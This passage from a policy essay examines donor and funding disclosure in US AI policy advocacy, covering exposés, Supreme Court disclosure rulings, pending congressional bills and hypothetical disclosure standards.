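Three days after Bass's post, Crozier (2026) made a related charge in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) followed within the week. It argues, as people in the field have, that investors in AI laboratories also support the institutions that assess them. It then adds that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that an adviser to an OpenAI grant programme once proposed ways to limit Donald Trump's reach on Facebook. These details might indicate where METR's staff stand in other debates, but they are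 not evidence about the quality of METR's tests.

In late October, Wang (2026) wrote in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student newspaper the Stanford Review, that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. Three weeks later, Williams (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement's closeness to AI companies leaves it too compromised to bring about a slowdown. Both could be partly right about different people, but readers can't tell which of them is right from a diagram of who funds whom.

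The sums in such exposés also need checking. A New York Post article repeated the Bull Moose Project's claim that a network around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion, and presented this as spending by AI "doomers". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the article deceptive. The figure is more than 80,000 Hours' estimate for the whole field, and Coefficient has given large sums to other causes, such as malaria prevention. The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer on the "huge ecosystem" behind AI safety, though his own group, Build American AI, does not publish its donors.

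The other accusers have backers too. The billionaire Philip Anschutz has long owned the Washington Examiner. Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded the Stanford Review as a student. Foundation for Freedom Online, which a former State Department official started, appears to collect donations through the Institute for Citizen-Focused Service. Williams wrote for AI Frontiers, a publication of the Center for AI Safety, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Someone could easily write an exposé of these ties, but it would be no better than the accusers' exposés unless the writer also found a mistake in them.

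### Membership lists and billionaires

Opponents of compulsory disclosure rely above all on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama had sued to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered the NAACP to hand over the names and addresses of its Alabama members, and fined it $100,000 when it named only its directors and officers. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the fine. It reasoned that disclosure would deter people from joining, because members whose names had come out in the past had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The state therefore needed a strong reason for wanting the list, and the names had no real bearing on whether the NAACP should have registered.

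In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court extended this protection to charities' major donors. California required charities to give its attorney general the donor list they file with the federal tax authority. The state promised to keep the lists confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The foundation, part of the billionaire Charles Koch's political network, sued along with a conservative law centre.

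The Court applied exacting scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the disclosure is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest and that the rule is narrowly tailored to that interest. California said it needed the donor lists to catch fraud, but it collected them from tens of thousands of charities a year and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. The Court voted six to three to strike down the rule for every charity. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority no longer required donors to show that disclosure was likely to harm them.

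The justices have since ruled unanimously on a narrower point, in a case about a New Jersey subpoena to a chain of pregnancy centres. They held that a demand for donors' names can itself deter people from giving, even before a court enforces it, according to Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. The centres could therefore challenge the subpoena in federal court.

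These rulings limit governments, including courts, so they can also help a nonprofit resist a company's subpoena, which a court would have to enforce. In 2010 a federal appeals court applied the same principle to let supporters of California's ban on same-sex marriage withhold internal campaign messages from their opponents. But the rulings do not restrict newspapers, and they give no group a reason to hide a donor who is happy to be named.

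The case for anonymity is weaker for billionaires than it was for the NAACP's members. Rich donors can receive death threats too, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation presented evidence of threats and violence against its supporters. But rich donors can pay for guards, and nobody can fire them. The public also gains more from knowing their names. Alabama would have learned almost nothing about how the NAACP made decisions from one ordinary member's name, whereas a legislator can learn a lot about a think tank from the name of someone who pays a third of its budget.

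In AI policy, the closest parallel to the NAACP's members is probably employees of AI companies who give small sums to groups that criticise their employers. OpenAI's demand for the names of all Encode's donors, with no minimum amount, would have covered any of its own staff who had given $50. Some OpenAI employees have donated openly to super PACs that support safety rules, so not everyone is afraid to be named, but those who are would have avoided appearing on a public donor list.

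In *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld rules that make groups disclose who pays for election advertisements. But in a 1982 case, the Court excused the Socialist Workers Party from naming its contributors because the party had evidence of harassment. Courts can therefore protect threatened donors without letting every donor stay anonymous, though a small group would need a lawyer to prove that it qualifies for an exemption.

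### Does the source matter if the claim is true?

A claim isn't false because of who paid for it. Calvin said that OpenAI had sent Governor Newsom a letter asking him to weaken SB 53. The letter was already online, so readers could check what OpenAI had requested, and its contents would have been the same if Musk had paid Calvin's salary.

Funding matters when the audience has to take someone's word. Suppose an aide thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a proposed safety test is unworkable, and asks an engineer with no stake in the matter. The engineer would say "unworkable" 80 per cent of the time if that were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. If the engineer says it, the aide should now put the chance at 80 per cent:

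0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80

A trade association whose members would have to pay for the test might say "unworkable" 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent if it were false. Hearing it from the association should barely move the aide:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The association's interest makes its statement nearly worthless as evidence, but the aide is still 51 per cent confident in the claim and has no reason to drop below 50. People who reject a claim because an interested party made it are treating worthless evidence as evidence against the claim. The same reasoning applies to a safety group whose funder wants the test to become law.

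A statement can also be more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great", and said he might be risking his career. Goldman quoted him alongside outside critics, but Achiam's criticism deserves more weight than theirs because he had much more to lose.

Readers can check every claim in a report and still be misled, because someone chose which claims to publish. An evaluator might run ten tests, find problems in two, and write an accurate report on the other eight. A reader who repeated those eight would find no mistakes but would still get the wrong idea of the model. Anyone who knows that the developer paid for the report and had a say in its contents has a reason to ask about missing tests. *The OpenAI Files* used confidential conversations that readers cannot see,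 so it is reasonable to ask who funded the Midas Project. OpenAI could have asked that without also demanding every document the group had about the company's governance.

### Do open groups suffer more?

Groups that publish their donors often suspect that they get more abuse than groups that don't, and some evidence supports this. METR and Tarbell, which both name their funders, were targets in September 2026. Politico's reporting on the Horizon fellows drew heavily on what Horizon and its funder had published on their own websites. The Quincy Institute's funding totals also make think tanks that disclose their donors look worse than those that don't.

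Groups that kept donors secret were criticised too. Kwon pointed to gaps in Encode's disclosure when he defended the subpoena. The Secure AI Project names no donors, so critics cited its leaders' old jobs at Open Philanthropy instead. Transformer criticised Public First Action for hiding most of its donors. Partial disclosure may be the worst position, since critics can use the names they have and speculate about the rest. But the Midas Project received a subpoena even though its small income was on public record.

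These cases are a poor sample because open groups are easier to write exposés about, while a journalist who finds nothing about a secretive group may have no story. Published attacks would therefore target open groups more often even if opponents disliked both kinds equally. A fairer test would compare groups of similar size and views that differ in how much they disclose, and count the subpoenas, hostile articles and lost donors over several years. It would also have to separate attacks that stopped a group's work from those that only annoyed its staff. Encode, for example, kept lobbying for SB 53 after the deputy's visit, and Newsom signed the bill the following month.

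## What would a better standard require?

If every group had to publish the same information about its funding, open groups would no longer be easier to attack than secretive ones. Nobody has written a complete standard of this kind for AI policy, but members of Congress, watchdogs, researchers and a government institute have proposed parts of one.

### Nine bills in Congress

| Bill | What the public would learn | Who would have to comply | Latest recorded action |
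|---|---|---|---|
| DISCLOSE Act (S. 3991, H.R. 7802) | Donors of more than $10,000 behind election spending | Groups and companies that spend over $10,000 on elections | In committee in both chambers |
| Sunlight on SuperPACs Act | Three largest donors and their amounts, on the advertisement itself | Super PACs | Introduced September 2026 |
| Crow and Deluzio's "pop-up" super PAC bill | Late gifts of more than $1,000, within 48 hours | PACs | Announced June 2026 |
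| Foreign Funding Transparency Act (H.R. 9772) | Total received from foreign donors | Nonprofits with $200,000 in receipts or $500,000 in assets | Sent to the full House, August 2026 |
| Stopping Foreign Influence in Elections Act (H.R. 9771) | Nothing new; it restricts gifts instead | Nonprofits with any foreign donor | Committee approval, July 2026 |
| Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act (H.R. 9721) | Details of each project that a nonprofit hosts | Nonprofits that lend projects their legal status | Committee approval, July 2026 |
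| Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act (H.R. 3966) | Gifts of more than $10,000 from foreign governments and parties | Charities, including think tanks | None since June 2025 |
| Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act (S. 856) | Foreign governments and parties that help direct lobbying, even without paying for it | Registered lobbyists | Passed the Senate, December 2025; waiting in the House |
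| Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act (H.R. 7231) | Lobbying that now goes unreported | People and activities outside the current lobbying law | In a House committee since January 2026 |

The DISCLOSE Act would have changed the 2026 midterms most. Senator Whitehouse's *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026) explains that a group could no longer hide a donor by moving the money through another organisation. Public First Action would probably have had to name the large donors behind the $24.3 million it passed to its super PACs. Groups would have 24 hours to report their spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026). A group that paid for election work from a separate fund would have to disclose only the donors to that fund. The new version also covers payments to social media influencers and narrows the exemption for donors who face threats, according to the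 House Administration Committee Democrats' *Pappas, Whitehouse Reintroduce Updated DISCLOSE Act* (2026). Groups would have more bookkeeping to do and would lose donors.

The Sunlight Act, as Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Mullin & Kaptur Introduce the Sunlight on SuperPACs Act* (2026) describes it, would have a super PAC's advertisements name its donors, but not whoever funded those donors. Advertisements from Jobs and Democracy would have named Public First Action, and those from Think Big would have named Leading the Future, both names that few viewers would have recognised.

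HuffPost's *Democrats Are Taking Aim At One Of The Most Deceptive Practices* (2026) reports that the pop-up bill would speed up disclosure of gifts made in the 20 days before an election. Under the bill, voters would have learned about a 20 October 2026 gift by 22 October, instead of a month after the vote.

Several of the other bills concern foreign money. Foreigners may not give to political committees, but the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9772, Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether a nonprofit that gives to a PAC has foreign donors. The bill would require the nonprofit to report on its tax return the total it received from all foreign donors and a separate total for each "country of concern", such as China or Russia. A grant from the Swiss funder Macroscopic Ventures would be included in the first total without being identified, and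 a grant from an American investor in AI companies would not count toward either.

Requiring these totals would have a negligible effect on federal receipts, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9772, the "Foreign Funding Transparency Act"* (2026). The work would fall to nonprofits, which would have to ask every donor about citizenship, according to Independent Sector's *House Committee Advances Nonprofit Bills in Partisan Markup*. Independent Sector, which represents nonprofits, objects even more to H.R. 9771. That bill would tax a nonprofit's gifts to political committees and 501(c)(4) groups at 100 per cent for two years after any foreign donation, so accepting one cheque from abroad could leave a charity unable to join a lobbying coalition.

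None of the nine would make a think tank name an American philanthropist or AI developer who paid for a policy paper. H.R. 3966 comes closest, but it covers only foreign governments and parties, according to Congressman Lance Gooden's *Gooden Introduces Bill to Expose Foreign Influence in U.S. Think Tanks, Nonprofits*. *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure* (Vandewalker, 2026) explains that the DISCLOSE Act deliberately lets nonprofits pay for lobbying without naming the donors. The *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would extend the lobbying law to more people, perhaps including analysts who spend less than a fifth of their time briefing Senate offices, but it does not address who funds the work.

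All nine bills lapse in early January unless Congress passes them. The DISCLOSE Act was still in a Senate committee in August, according to Policy Soup's *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026). The House had not acted on S. 856 by June, according to WTFVote's *Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act* (2025), and Congress Docket's *Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act* (2025) showed no movement on H.R. 3966. H.R. 9772 has reached the full House, but the committee vote was 23 to 18 along party lines, according to PwC's *Tax exempt org transparency and foreign influence bills advanced*. By contrast, all the DISCLOSE Act's sponsors are Democrats or caucus with them. Democrats take the majority in January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

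### Proposals that go beyond names

Tucker and colleagues made the broadest set of demands in their July article on the UN's AI panel. Three of their five recommendations concern how the panel works: it should explain how it weighs evidence and chooses priorities, publish records of its deliberations, and show where members disagree. These would also help with conflicts of interest, because readers who can see why the panel chose a topic have less need to guess its reasons from a list of members' ties.

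Their fourth recommendation is to publish members' declarations of interests and the amount and conditions of every gift, and to set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. The fifth is to have donors pay into a common or ring-fenced fund, so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work, and to put a firewall between the scientists and the UN office that runs the secretariat. The panel could adopt the first three recommendations itself, but the last two depend on governments and UN officials. Some donors may give less if they can't choose what their money pays for.

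Canada's AI safety institute asks for much less. Under its guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, evaluators should disclose their relationship with the company that built or deployed the model. An evaluator could comply with one sentence saying that the developer commissioned the test, without mentioning the fee or whether the developer could veto publication. The institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs that includes the United States, Britain and the EU. The network's *Best Practice* gives outside evaluators detailed advice on choosing and running tests, but none of its sections is about who pays them.

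In 2023 Jeff Kaufman, a writer in the effective altruism movement, made an even less demanding proposal, asking organisations to publish the conflict-of-interest policies they had already written, as the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations do. Other groups could then copy the good ones, and anyone worried about a particular case could check which rule should have applied. Charity Entrepreneurship, a charity incubator, responded by publishing its policy. Published policies would not, however, show readers whether anybody had followed them.

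The Campaign Legal Center considers disclosure too weak a remedy on its own. Its September report calls for stronger transparency rules and real enforcement of the rule that outside spenders must act independently of candidates. Above all, it wants to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit on elections. Overturning that framework would bind both Leading the Future and Public First, but it would require a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment.

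Bauer (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, looks for a limit on political spending that the current Supreme Court might accept. Federal law has restricted political spending by government contractors since 1940, but Bauer calls the prohibition "largely in name only". He wants Congress to strengthen it, which would affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because they sell to the government. A ban on company money would still leave executives free to give their own, as Greg Brockman did. It might also not cover Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, since Anthropic reserved that money for policy work.

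| What a proposal asks for | Who asks for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' names | DISCLOSE Act, Sunlight Act, pop-up bill, H.R. 3966 | Donors who want anonymity may stop giving |
| Amounts | Sunlight Act, Tucker and colleagues | Critics and rival fundraisers see how the group is financed |
| Conditions on gifts | Tucker and colleagues | Groups may have to renegotiate confidential contracts |
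| Personal holdings and relationships | Tucker and colleagues; ISED, for ties to developers | Less privacy for staff and their families |
| Recusal | Tucker and colleagues | The work loses people who know the subject |
| Refusal of some money | Bauer, H.R. 9771 | Smaller budgets |
| Pooled or ring-fenced funding | Tucker and colleagues; DISCLOSE Act, as an option | Donors have less say and may give less |
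| Outside checking | Campaign Legal Center, Tucker and colleagues | Somebody has to pay the checkers |

The conditions attached to funding get surprisingly little attention. Epoch's contract with OpenAI kept it from naming OpenAI as its funder, and a rule on such conditions would have exposed that clause or stopped Epoch from agreeing to it.

### Three invented cases

The mildest standard based on these proposals would require a group to name its direct funders on its website and publish its conflict-of-interest policy. The strictest would require the document itself to list the original donor, the amount, the conditions and any relevant personal holdings. It would also require people with a conflict of interest to step aside, and it would let an outsider check the facts.

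Suppose a foundation that favours AI licensing gives a fellowship programme $200,000, and that money covers the whole salary of a fellow who helps a senator draft a licensing bill. Under the mild standard, the programme's website lists the foundation among twenty funders and the fellow among forty placements. A patient reader could connect the two, but would not learn that the foundation funds the whole salary or that the fellow works on licensing. Under the strict standard, the senator's public report on the fellow names the foundation and states the amount and the subjects the fellow works on, and the fellow does not work on the bill.

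The senator then has an AI expert who can't work on the most important AI bill of the year. Pooled funding might be a better answer. If many donors paid into one fund and none paid for a particular fellow, the fellow could work on licensing with less of a conflict. But the programme would still choose the candidates, and a pool of ten foundations that all favour licensing would be little more neutral than one.

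The second case is a coalition called Parents for Safer Chatbots, whose entire $10 million budget comes from a developer. The coalition emails school groups asking them to support a state bill that would cap damages in lawsuits against chatbot makers. The mild standard would require the coalition to name the developer on its website, which most recipients of the email will never visit. The strict standard would require a sentence at the top of the email saying that the developer supplied all the money and approved the text of the bill. Some groups would then refuse to sign, and the rest would know whom they were helping. No bill in the table would require that sentence, because the coalition is campaigning for a state law, not a candidate.

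Even with the disclosure sentence, the developer can afford a statewide campaign, unlike the families who might sue it. Recusal makes no sense for a coalition that exists to promote one bill, and the coalition would have to close if it refused the developer's money.

In the last case, an investor owns $50 million of shares in a developer and gives a think tank $2 million a year, a quarter of its budget. The think tank publishes a report against a bill that would make developers pay for outside safety tests. Under the mild standard, the think tank names the investor on a list of supporters. Under the strict standard, it also states on the report's first page how much the investor gives, what share of the budget that is, how large the investor's stake in the developer is, and whether the investor saw a draft. The strict standard also requires a reviewer who receives no money from the investor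 to check the analysis.

But the think tank may not know about the shares. Private investors don't usually publish their portfolios, so the rule would work only if donors had to declare relevant holdings before giving. Readers would also struggle to tell which way the shares might bias the report, since compulsory tests would cost the developer money but might hurt smaller competitors more. And the think tank would still need another $2 million next year. It could remove that pressure only by giving up the money or the subject, and readers might then lose a report that was correct.

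### How large a gift, and how far back?

Thresholds in current proposals range from zero to $10,000. Inside Political Law's *Congress Weighs Foreign Agent Disclosure and Registration Bills* (2025) describes a bill that appeared to make a nonprofit register as a foreign agent after receiving any amount from a person in a country of concern. A large charity would have to investigate its smallest donors. Vandewalker wants to raise the disclosure threshold for campaign donations from $200 to at least $800, because inflation has reduced its value since 1980. He would also stop publishing donors' street addresses. Both changes would suit AI policy, where small donors may work for the companies a group criticises.

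A fixed disclosure threshold suits some groups badly. A gift of $10,000 would have been at least 13 per cent of the Midas Project's income in the year before its subpoena, but a tiny share of RAND's. A percentage threshold can miss large gifts. Under the EU register's 10 per cent rule, someone could give €600,000 a year to a think tank with a €6.3 million budget and stay unnamed. It would work better to use both thresholds for different purposes. A group would put anyone who gives more than $10,000 in a year on a public list, and would also name in its reports anyone who supplies more than, say, 5 per cent of its budget. Adding up each donor's gifts over the year would stop donors from avoiding disclosure by splitting a large gift.

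Tracing money through intermediaries is harder. If a 501(c)(4) raises $80 million and passes $24 million to a super PAC, nobody can say whose dollars moved. A rule could treat 30 per cent of every gift as election money, so a donor who gave $1 million would be listed as the source of $300,000, but a donor who had forbidden the use of their gift for elections would object. The DISCLOSE Act's separate fund avoids that dispute, though gifts for a group's other work still free up money for elections.

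Think tanks could reasonably stop tracing their funding at the person or organisation that chose them as the recipient. Someone who recommends a grant from a donor-advised fund has made that choice, so the think tank should name that person as well as the fund's sponsor. Coefficient Giving is less clear-cut because its staff investigate the grants but one couple supplies most of the money. Naming both Coefficient Giving and the couple would take a few extra words. The Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act would do little to make these names public. It would tax "improper conduit arrangements", according to BDO's *Proposed Tax-Exempt Transparency Rules Could Reshape Nonprofit Reporting Requirements* (2026), but its disclosure rules exempt donor-advised funds.

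### Where the notice appears

A better standard would require disclosures to appear on the document itself, so that they stay with it when an aide forwards the file or a reporter prints it. Readers find a disclosure on a web page only if they already suspect something and look for it, and the page's owner can change it later. Horizon removed a phrase about catastrophic risks from its fellowship page, and Open Philanthropy took down most of its old disclosures about staff relationships.

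A first page has no room for sixty donors, and a six-second advertisement has room for hardly any. A practical standard would require a sentence on the document that names the largest funders and anyone with a direct stake in its subject, with a link to a dated list of donors. For lobbying in person, the same sentence could go in a written note to the staff.

### Friends and spouses

Kaufman ended his proposal by disclosing that his wife sat on GiveWell's board, had led another effective altruism charity and worked for a third. His own employer had received money from Open Philanthropy. He had not shown his wife the post. In a field where one household can have that many ties, a rule requiring people to disclose every friendship would produce long lists that few people would read, and would make facts about others public without their consent.

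Readers rarely need the names of the people involved. A funder could write that "a close relative of the person who approved this grant works for the recipient", and publish how many times a year its staff recused themselves. It could keep the details in a private register for an outside auditor. Senior people should have to disclose more, because their jobs are public and their decisions are larger. Some professional ties should be disclosed in the same way. Publishing a conflict-of-interest policy also helps outsiders raise questions about such ties. After Charity Entrepreneurship published its policy, a commenter asked whether board members who had founded charities through its own programme had a conflict of interest.

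### Who would enforce it

Legal rules can fail when no one is able to enforce them. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that the law already forbids super PACs from hiding their real suppliers behind shell companies, which the Center accuses Think Big and American Mission of doing. But the FEC had too few members to rule on the Center's complaint before the election, and the DISCLOSE Act would send the reports it requires to the same commission.

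Voluntary rules can be enforced only if someone can withhold money or access. Public First Action could name its donors now, as Transformer has urged, but no rule penalizes it for declining. Coefficient Giving could require disclosure in its grant agreements, which would cover much of the AI safety field at once. The requirement would not cover groups funded by developers and investors, so safety groups would disclose more while their opponents disclosed no more than they do now.

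Congress could treat both sides alike by making funding disclosure a condition of testifying at its hearings. The House writes its own rules at the start of each Congress, without needing approval from the Senate or the president, and could add private donors to its Truth in Testimony form in January. Every witness from a think tank, evaluator or trade association would then have to name the main funders of their work on the subject. Witnesses could still lie or forget, but the House publishes the forms, so journalists and rival groups could compare the answers with foundations' tax returns.
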